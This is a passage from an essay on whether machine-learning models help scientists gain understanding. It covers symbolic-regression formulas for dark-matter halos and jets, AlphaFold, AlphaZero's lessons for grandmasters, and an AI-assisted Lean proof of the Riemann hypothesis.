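Cranmer and colleagues tested their method on a problem with no known answer. They wanted to predict how much denser than average the matter is around a halo, which is a clump of dark matter, from the properties of the halo and its neighbours. Their data were 215,854 halos from a simulation of the universe.

A scientist might design a formula by adding up the mass of all neighbours within a fixed distance, about 60 million light years, and adjusting the total for the halo's own mass M. The method instead produced

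δ = C₁ + e / (C₂ + C₃M), where e is the sum over all neighbours of (C₄ + Mⱼ) / (C₅ + (C₆rⱼ)^C₇)

Here δ is the excess density, Mⱼ is a neighbour's mass, rⱼ is its distance, and the C's are fitted constants. Each neighbour counts for less the farther away it is, with no sharp cut-off. The average error was 0.0882, compared with 0.121 for the hand-designed formula and 0.421 for predicting the same value everywhere. Cranmer and colleagues were surprised that their formula did better than the hand-designed one. But theirs has seven fitted constants and the hand-designed one has three, so part of the gain may come from its extra flexibility.

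They also left the densest fifth of the halos out of training and then predicted them. Without those halos, the search still found a formula of the same form, which suggests the form doesn't depend on a few extreme cases.

| Model | Average error on halos seen in training | Average error on the hidden, denser halos |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 0.0634 | 0.142 |
| Formula taken from the network | 0.0811 | 0.0892 |

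The network was more accurate than the formula on halos like those in the training data, but its error more than doubled on denser ones, while the formula's rose by only a tenth. Advocates of readable models often say that short formulas extrapolate better, and this one did. Both were built to reproduce a simulation, though, so the test does not show how well the formula would work on real halos.

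Another version of the formula uses speeds instead of masses. Its error is 0.120, about the same as the hand-designed formula, which needs the masses. This could be useful because astronomers can observe speeds more directly than masses. The speeds probably work because heavier halos pull their neighbours along faster.

The formula predicts well, but its physical meaning is only partly known. Cranmer and colleagues could explain why nearby and heavier neighbours have more influence, but left the rest of its form to a future study. In their 2025 review, Wetzel and colleagues still present it as a remarkable result, but they describe what it predicts without explaining why it has that form.

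### A quantity that collider physicists had overlooked

At the Large Hadron Collider, quarks and gluons produce narrow sprays of particles called jets. A fast-moving W boson can decay into two quarks whose sprays merge into one jet with two cores of energy instead of one. Physicists have designed many quantities, called observables, to recognise such jets, but neural networks trained on images of the jets do slightly better. In *Mapping Machine-Learned Physics into a Human-Readable Space*, Faucett, Thaler and Whiteson (2020) tried to find out what information a network used that six established observables missed.

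They had five million simulated jets. They looked at pairs made up of one W jet and one ordinary jet, and picked out those that the network and the six observables ranked in a different order. They then calculated 7,545 candidate observables for these pairs and chose the one that agreed with the network most often. It is a sum over every combination of four points a, b, c and d in the jet:

z_a² z_b² z_c² z_d² √(θ_ab θ_bc θ_ac θ_ad)

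Here z is a point's share of the jet's momentum, and θ is the angle between two points. If all the energy lies in two directions, at least two of a, b and c must share a direction, so the angle between them is zero and the whole term is zero. The observable is therefore zero for a perfect two-core jet and grows as a jet departs from that pattern. Because the shares are squared, energetic particles count the most.

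The table shows how often different sets of inputs ranked a W jet above an ordinary one.

| Inputs | Pairs in the right order (%) |
|---|---|
| Six established observables | 95.04 |
| The six and the new observable | 95.28 |
| The six and the number of particles | 95.25 |
| Mass, momentum and seven observables chosen by the search | 95.28 |
| Neural network using the whole image | 95.31 |

The new observable closes nearly all of the gap, but so does the number of particles in the jet, which physicists already knew about. The new observable also does not fully explain the network. The six observables agreed with the network on 97.1 percent of pairs, and adding the new one left that figure unchanged, so the two models still disagreed on about 3 percent of pairs even though they reached the same score. People can read the seven observables, but a small neural network combines them into a decision.

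The search did show what kind of information was missing. Theorists prefer observables that stay the same when a particle splits into two that travel together, because they can calculate these reliably. The new observable changes because it squares each particle's share. A particle with a 0.4 share contributes 0.16, while two with 0.2 each contribute 0.08 in total. The best candidate that theorists could reliably calculate reached only 95.07 percent, so a physicist who wants the extra accuracy must accept an observable that is harder to calculate from theory.

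Faucett and colleagues also found that the black box helped the search. When they selected observables by the true labels instead of by agreement with the network, the score stalled at about 95.1 percent because search time was wasted on pairs that are impossible to rank correctly.

The gain is small, and Gambhir and colleagues point out that much of the apparent improvement in sorting jets disappears in the final measurement.

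### Scaling laws built in stages

Xia and Zhang argue that searching for a complete law in one step tends to produce long, meaningless formulas. Their method, which runs on PySR, builds a law in stages. It first combines the measured quantities into dimensionless numbers, in which all the units cancel. It then searches for intermediate quantities that predict the result, and finally looks for changes of variable that make the data fall on a single curve.

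They tested the method on data from Johann Nikuradse's classic experiments on the friction of water in rough pipes. The friction depends on the roughness of the wall relative to the pipe's diameter, ε/d, and on the Reynolds number Re, which compares the flow's momentum with the fluid's viscosity. The method recovered a law published by Nigel Goldenfeld, in which the friction multiplied by Re^(1/4) depends only on Re^(3/4) · ε/d. It then added Re^(1/2) · (ε/d + 0.019) to that quantity, which cut the average error from 3.55 to 2.88 percent.

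A reader can see where the addition matters. At a roughness of 0.01 and a Reynolds number of 100,000, the original quantity is 56 and the addition is 9. At a roughness of 0.001 and a Reynolds number of 10,000, the original quantity is 1 and the addition is 2, so the fitted addition is larger than the quantity from the established law.

Another result concerns a layer of fluid heated from below. The Nusselt number, Nu, measures how much heat gets through, and the Rayleigh number, Ra, measures how strongly the heating drives the flow. Xia and Zhang report a new straight-line law:

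log(Nu · αΔT) = ⅓ log(Ra · (αΔT)³) − 1.2

Here αΔT is how much the fluid expands between the cold and the hot side. Xia and Zhang describe it as a previously overlooked quantity that gives a deeper account of the physics. But a third of log (αΔT)³ is log αΔT, which also appears on the left, so it cancels. This leaves Nu = 0.063 Ra^(1/3), if the logarithms are to base 10, which has the form of the classical law. They note that their formula is consistent with that law, but not that the new quantity cancels out.

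The new version may still look like a better fit on a graph, because multiplying by αΔT moves each point parallel to the line, spreading the points over a longer range without changing their distance from the line. Anyone who knows the rules of logarithms can work this out from the formula, but the same redundancy would be hard to spot inside a neural network.

The method also gave a corrected formula for the depth of the hole that a laser melts in metal, raising the R² from 0.977 to 0.982. The correction depends on a number X that describes the metal and the beam width. The data cover three metals, one of them at two beam widths, so X takes only a handful of values. The fit improved most for aluminium. With so few values of X, a correction that merely singled out aluminium might do as well, much as random numbers could identify the isoxazoles in the C–N coupling data. Data on a fourth metal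 that conducts heat well would be a fair test of the correction.

Xia and Zhang, who work in aeronautics, used existing measurements and simulations throughout. They acknowledge that choosing between equivalent formulas still sometimes takes a researcher's physical intuition, and that the method can only relate concepts people have already defined, such as force.

### Formulas that can be proved

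All of these formulas could still be wrong outside the data. Theoretical physicists can sometimes avoid this problem when they want a short formula for something that an accepted theory already determines. They can calculate small cases exactly, guess the pattern and then prove it.

Scattering amplitudes, the numbers from which physicists calculate the probability of a particular outcome when particles collide, are an example. Textbooks usually treat certain amplitudes as zero at the simplest level of calculation when all but one of the particles spin in the same direction relative to their motion. *Single-minus gluon tree amplitudes are nonzero* (2026) disputes this for gluons, which carry the strong force, and *Single-minus graviton tree amplitudes are nonzero* (2026) does so for gravitons, the hypothetical carriers of gravity.

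For five gravitons, the full expression has 44 terms. In one region of the particles' momenta, it shrinks to

([21] + [31] + [41]) × ([32] + [42]) × [43]

Each bracket is a number calculated from the momenta of two particles. Every factor has one bracket fewer than the one before, so a reader can guess the formula for six gravitons, which would be impossible from 44 terms.

A proof settles whether such a guess is right, no matter whether a physicist, a search program or a language model proposed it. A proved formula also meets Rowan and Doostan's definition of interpretable, because someone has derived it from accepted principles. But a proof is possible only where the theory is already known. It can reveal an overlooked consequence of the theory but not a mistake in it, and a chemist with only a table of solubilities has no theory from which to derive a formula.

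### Learning with machine learning and learning from it

Gambhir and colleagues write that physicists have learned a great deal with machine learning. Their main example is jet sorting, which has greatly improved measurements at colliders. Physicists could use the sorting programs only because they could check them against the Standard Model's predictions.

Readable formulas have contributed to this kind of progress mostly as fast substitutes for slow calculations. At the Royal Society meeting in 2025, Deaglan Bartlett presented formulas for how matter clusters on large scales. Bartlett and colleagues describe them as far more effective than current neural-network versions, though Bartlett is assessing his own work.

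Gambhir and colleagues distinguish this from learning something from machine learning, which would mean that machine learning had explained something new. They say that has "not yet" happened in particle physics, where, as in astrophysics and cosmology, most of the progress has come from more sensitive measurements and tighter limits on possible new effects.

The collider study supports this verdict, since its new observable improved a tool for sorting jets but did not reveal a new particle or force. Jesse Thaler helped write both that study and the 2026 review, so he knew about the observable when he and his colleagues wrote "not yet". The amplitude papers contain new results in particle physics, but these follow from existing theory, not from patterns found in data.

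Outside particle physics, the evidence is less clear. Gambhir and colleagues credit machine learning with new insights in cosmology, including the origin of some properties of present-day dark matter halos and a previously unknown way for surveys of galaxy clusters to calibrate themselves. They attribute these insights to studies that made explainability a priority, not to short formulas. The dusty plasma result is another candidate for a new insight, since it conflicted with textbook theory. The dark matter formula is a weaker candidate until somebody explains its shape, especially since the search for a law of galaxies described earlier could not recover even the formula used to generate its own artificial data.

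The answer also depends on how much a discovery has to explain. Grosso, Winterhalder and colleagues (2026) point out in *VERaiPHY*, an introduction to a series on statistical standards for machine learning in physics, that a network could reproduce data perfectly and contain the value of a fundamental constant without anyone knowing. They argue that results must reach the level of a theory to be useful in fundamental physics. An example is a Lagrangian that describes the basic particles and their interactions. None of the new formulas found by search comes close to that level.

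Bartlett and colleagues doubt that symbolic regression will find new laws as fundamental as general relativity, since physicists may already have established many of them. They see more opportunity in systems where many simple parts interact and nobody can derive the overall behaviour from the laws for each part, such as superconductors, forming galaxies and the plasma in the atmospheres of stars. Halos and dusty plasmas are also such systems. Particle physics offers less opportunity because the Standard Model already accounts for nearly all of its data, so there are few unexplained patterns to find.

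## Discovery without a readable model

Symbolic regression was designed to automate what Kepler did, but the best-known successes of AI in science did not produce a formula. Prominent AI work began with programs that search for equations and has moved to neural networks that predict protein shapes or the weather without an explicit law. *Can AI Follow in Einstein's Footsteps?* (Shalyt, Regev and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the history of physics in reverse, because people first predicted eclipses from their cycles, then found laws such as Kepler's, and later built theories such as relativity. Shalyt and colleagues regret the change, but it also suggests that scientists may not need readable models to make discoveries.

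### Where an idea comes from

The chemist August Kekulé said that he thought of benzene's ring structure after dreaming of a snake eating its own tail. Chemists don't treat the dream as evidence for or against the ring. Philosophers of science distinguish the context of discovery, in which scientists think of an idea, from the context of justification, in which they test it.

The philosopher Eamon Duede applies this distinction to neural networks. A network's opacity is a problem when scientists present its output as a finding, because nobody can examine the reasons behind the output. The opacity does not weaken the result if the output only leads them to an idea that they then establish by other means.

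One of his cases concerns knots, which in mathematics are closed loops. Mathematicians describe a knot with geometric quantities, which measure the space around it, and with algebraic ones, such as a whole number called the signature. In 2021, a team that included mathematicians and DeepMind researchers trained a network to predict the signature from the geometric quantities, to see whether the two were related. The network was right about 78 percent of the time. The team then measured how strongly its error responded to each input, and three stood out. The mathematicians combined these into a new quantity, the natural slope, and guessed how it was related to the signature. They found knots for which the guess was wrong, revised it, and proved the new version.

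The proof does not mention the network, so the network's opacity has no bearing on whether the theorem is true. But the theorem is a short formula that other mathematicians can read. The case therefore shows that a black box can lead people to a readable law, but it doesn't show that they can do without a readable law. The team also relied on a post-hoc explanation to pick out the three inputs. Duede replies that they could have found these inputs by trying combinations, so the explanation only saved time.

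Duede's other case is a network that researchers trained in 2018 to forecast where aftershocks would follow a large earthquake. It reached an ROC–AUC of 0.85, against 0.583 for the best existing theory. When the researchers compared its forecasts with known physical quantities, three that geophysicists had not considered relevant explained nearly all the variation in the forecasts. A year later, Arnaud Mignan and Marco Broccardo matched the network's score with a logistic regression that had two fitted parameters, compared with the network's more than 13,000. This does not refute Duede's argument, since he claims only that opacity did no harm. But a readable model could have led researchers to the same physics.

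The argument also depends on somebody checking the idea, and some ideas take much longer to check than others. Mathematicians can look for a counterexample by computer, but a chemist may need weeks to make one compound. If a network relies on a shortcut, as the C–N coupling model could have, chemists waste those weeks on its bad suggestions, even if nobody publishes a false result.

### AlphaFold

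AlphaFold, a neural network from Google DeepMind, predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. It has predicted shapes for nearly all of the 200 million proteins that researchers have identified, and more than two million people have used it, according to the 2024 Nobel Prize announcement, which Mizrahi quotes in *AI4Science and the Context Distinction*. Mizrahi turns the philosophers' distinction into a rule that scientists may use black boxes such as AlphaFold to come up with ideas, but not to justify them.

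Many uses of AlphaFold follow this rule. Suppose a biologist looks at the predicted shape of an enzyme and guesses which amino acid binds the target molecule. The biologist can test the guess by replacing that amino acid and seeing whether the enzyme stops working, so the evidence comes from the experiment.

Other uses rely on predictions that nobody checks by experiment. The Protein Data Bank, the public archive of measured structures, holds only about 250,000, so nobody will measure most of the 200 million predicted structures. A biologist who compares the predicted shapes of thousands of proteins treats the predictions as data. Mizrahi argues that a black box's outputs cannot be justified, because nobody can say how it works.

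That seems too strict, since a record of correct predictions is also evidence. In a regular contest called CASP, programs predict protein structures that laboratories have worked out but not yet published, and AlphaFold's results there convinced biologists. AlphaFold also gives each part of a structure a confidence score, so users know where to be careful. Doboszewski and Elder defend this kind of trust, which has the usual weakness that a good record on familiar proteins is weaker evidence about unusual ones.

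In other work, Duede argues that the reasons for trusting deep learning differ from the reasons for trusting instruments or experts. AlphaFold illustrates the difference. A microscope's maker can explain its optics and an expert can answer questions, but a biologist who doubts one of AlphaFold's structures can only check its confidence score, consider AlphaFold's past accuracy or test the structure in the laboratory.

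AlphaFold has added a great deal of knowledge without providing a readable formula or an explanation of how a chain of amino acids folds. Mizrahi quotes a group of protein scientists who compare using AlphaFold to skipping to the last scene of a film, where the viewer learns the ending but not the reasons for it. A biologist who wants to design a drug may need only the predicted structure.

### Instrument, inspiration and agent

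In *On scientific understanding with artificial intelligence*, Krenn, Pollice and colleagues (2022) call AlphaFold an oracle and ask how AI could bring understanding as well as predictions. They use de Regt's test, by which scientists understand something if they can foresee its consequences without a full calculation. They distinguish three roles for a computer, based on the literature and dozens of scientists' accounts.

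The first is an instrument, or "computational microscope", that shows what experiments cannot. For example, simulations of the coronavirus's spike protein revealed new functions of the sugars attached to it, from which biologists drew general lessons. This role is now routine, and Shalyt and colleagues report that networks often beat conventional programs at simulating complex systems such as fluids. But the spike simulations were based on known physics, and scientists may find it harder to draw general lessons from a network that isn't.

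The second role is to inspire new ideas. A computer search for the structure of ammonia under high pressure found alternating layers of NH₂ and NH₄ where chemists expected closely packed NH₃. The researchers recognised this as spontaneous ionisation, a familiar idea from acid–base chemistry, and can now apply it to other materials without a simulation. Language models have greatly expanded this role, for instance by proposing formulas in particle physics that people can then prove. *The Industrialization of Research* (Jeannot, 2026) describes how, in May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by Paul Erdős about points in the plane, using tools from algebraic number theory that nobody had thought to apply to the problem.

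In the third role, the computer itself understands, meaning that it generalises from observations and applies concepts to new phenomena. Krenn and colleagues found no example in 2022. In June 2026, Jimenez, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) still wrote of AI scientists in *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery* that "We are not yet there". But they also report that Denario, a system of cooperating AI agents that some of them built, found by itself the hidden symmetries that keep certain alternative theories of gravity free of unphysical behaviour. The Erdős result fits the definition at least as well, because the model carried a concept from one field to another. By the outcome-based test that Krenn and colleagues chose, it is no longer clear that the third role has no examples.

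If a computer does understand something, scientists still have to learn it from the computer.

### Teaching grandmasters

Jeannot compares theories made by AI to the moves of chess engines. Even the strongest grandmasters cannot always say why an engine prefers a move, but they trust the engine because it wins. A study by Lisa Schut and colleagues, with Google DeepMind, suggests that people can still learn from such an engine.

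Researchers studied AlphaZero, which had learned chess only by playing against itself. Its network turns every position into a long list of numbers. The researchers searched these numbers for patterns that distinguished positions where AlphaZero followed one kind of plan from positions where it followed another. They kept a pattern only if a weaker version of the network could learn it from examples and if it was uncommon in human play.

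Four grandmasters then solved a set of positions that illustrated the patterns, studied AlphaZero's moves in those positions, and solved new positions based on the same patterns. All four did better on the new set. They learned from examples, as chess students usually do, without being given a formula.

The study is small and has no comparison group, so any improvement could come from practice or from easier positions in the last stage instead of from learning. The conditions were also favourable, because AlphaZero was plainly stronger than the grandmasters and every position came with an answer. A chemist who learns from a network's predictions about new compounds doesn't know whether those predictions are better than their own. The chemist also needs somebody to find the patterns, which took specialists in this study. Still, the grandmasters resemble scientists more closely than the online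 volunteers in most studies of readable models do, because they were experts in their own field and not necessarily in machine learning.

### Proofs that people have not read

On November 20, 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. He had found it with the company's AI model, Claude. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and there was no paper for people to read. Alpöge explained that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages (Torres, 2026, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*). Reading the code at one line per second, day and night, would take more than six months.

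The proof is correct. The day after its release, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified four points:

- The hypothesis itself is stated correctly in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics.
- The code runs without errors.
- It proves exactly that statement.
- Several independently written programs accept the proof.

Only the first point requires people to read mathematics, and the statement is short. Experts had examined it carefully, so nobody had to follow the 17 million lines to know that the hypothesis is true.

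Understanding the proof takes longer. Rubinstein (2026) wrote *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, a 265-page guide, with the help of three AI systems. The guide reduces the hypothesis to thirteen simpler claims, none of which it fully proves. A shorter version of the Lean proof, with 76,000 lines, appeared within days and should make the proof easier to understand.

Ten weeks before the proof, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, published a declaration, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026), which Terence Tao posted. They accept that AI can solve major problems, but call solving them "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. In the past, whoever solved a famous problem almost certainly had a new idea, which others then simplified until students could learn it from a textbook. The medallists fear that AI companies will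 produce answers too fast for anyone to do this work.

Gowers (2026), in *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, agrees with much of the declaration but not with its ranking of goals. Some mathematicians seek understanding in order to solve problems and others do the reverse, and he doesn't want to call either approach wrong. Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind goes further in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), calling understanding "in some sense, a luxury" and pointing out that mathematicians already rely on theorems they have not fully understood.

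Physicists and chemists differ in the same way. One chemist who needs a better catalyst may be content with a prediction that works, while another wants to know the mechanism. But mathematicians can treat understanding as a separate goal because Lean has verified the proof, and no program can do the same for a solubility model. Jeannot notes that scientists use theories they understand to find errors, think of new hypotheses and recognise where a theory breaks down. Laboratory scientists who give up understanding therefore also lose one way to find mistakes.

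Shalyt and colleagues raise the possibility that some future discoveries will rest on mathematics that AI systems can pass to one another but cannot explain to people. In that case, requiring human understanding might only slow progress. They still want explicit theories that experiments can refute, partly because scientists can learn from a failed theory which assumption to question, but can only adjust a black box that fails.

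### Models made for agents to read

Scientists increasingly hand data analysis to AI agents, which fit a model, read it and report back. Singh, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTIC-IMODELS*, therefore designed models for agents to read. They had coding agents invent new kinds of model, then repeatedly test and revise them to be both accurate and legible. To measure legibility, they gave a language model, GPT-4o, only the printed description of a fitted model and asked questions about its behaviour. The 200 questions included what the model predicts for a given input and which input matters most.

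One printed description was a simple equation, y = 2.98x₀ + 1.97x₁ + 0.03x₂ + 0.01. In the published example, GPT-4o answered three of four questions about it correctly. It failed the one that required working backwards from an output to the input, which a chemist can do on paper. Singh and colleagues point out that a decision tree would have made that question easier, because it shows the possible outputs at the ends of its branches.

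The next table gives the scores on 157 questions that the coding agents did not see while they worked. The accuracy rank is an average over 65 datasets, and the best possible rank is 0.

| Model | Questions answered correctly (%) | Accuracy rank |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary linear equation | 69 | between 0.60 and 0.82 |
| TabPFN, a black-box network | 17 | 0.16 |
| HingeEBM, invented by an agent | 71 | 0.19 |

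HingeEBM is about as readable to GPT-4o as a linear equation and almost as accurate as the black box. This agrees with Rudin's view that people don't have to give up much accuracy to get a readable model on tabular data.

Singh and colleagues then gave the new models to four AI agents that analysed 13 datasets, and compared each analysis with one by human experts. The agents' scores rose by 8 to 73 percent. GPT-4o gave these scores too, so a language model judged both how legible and how useful the new models were. GPT-4o was also an old model by late 2026, and stronger ones may understand descriptions that it could not. The tests did not measure whether a person could follow the new models. A chemist who relies on an agent to read a model is in much the same position as one with a black box, unless the chemist can check what the agent reports.

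### Checking a fluent explanation

*Explain the Black Box for the Sake of Science* (Mengaldo, 2024) proposes a way to learn from black-box models that predict better than people. Researchers first compute which data the model relied on. Experts, possibly assisted by a language model, then try to explain why those data matter and look for conflicts with accepted knowledge. Mengaldo requires that the account of what the model used be accurate, reproducible and understandable to scientists, and that the model have learned real causes, because otherwise scientists may end up explaining a coincidence.

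A language model can write a plausible explanation whether or not these conditions hold. In Rezaei and Krishnan's experiment with swapped ingredient names, the system produced fluent biochemistry about the wrong chemicals. Another experiment suggests that readers reward elaborate explanations. Li, Zoumpoulis and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligences and human scientists exhibit complementary strengths in theory building*, asked 25 language models, 13 senior social scientists and 60 doctoral students from various fields for theories about which academic papers discuss racial or gender inequality. Raters who did not know the source gave the AI theories higher marks for quality. The AI systems also matched or beat the average human on most predictions. The extra variables and causal paths in their theories may have impressed the raters, but they were not associated with more accurate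 predictions.

Physicists and chemists would probably be harder to impress in their own field, but they too can have the illusions of understanding that Messeri and Crockett describe.

An explanation's fluency therefore doesn't show that it describes the model, but a non-specialist can test whether it does. The chemist can give the explanation alone to a second AI system and ask it to predict the model's output for twenty compounds, much as Singh and colleagues tested their printed descriptions. If the predictions are wrong, the explanation has left something out. A short formula doesn't need this test, because the chemist can calculate the outputs directly.

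The chemist can test whether the explanation reflects the chemistry by refitting the model with the columns scrambled and asking for a new explanation. If the new explanation is just as convincing, neither is evidence. The chemist can also ask the agent which results the explanation rules out, then measure a compound for which the explanation and its closest competing explanation predict different results.

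Rubinstein's guide to the Riemann proof is a good example of what to ask an AI system for. It numbers the claims it does not prove and identifies what it takes from the Lean code. Rubinstein ran his separate check of the proof with an AI agent, but he published the scripts and a dated log so others can repeat every step without trusting him or the agent. When an agent explains a model, a chemist could likewise ask for the scripts behind each number and a list of untested statements.
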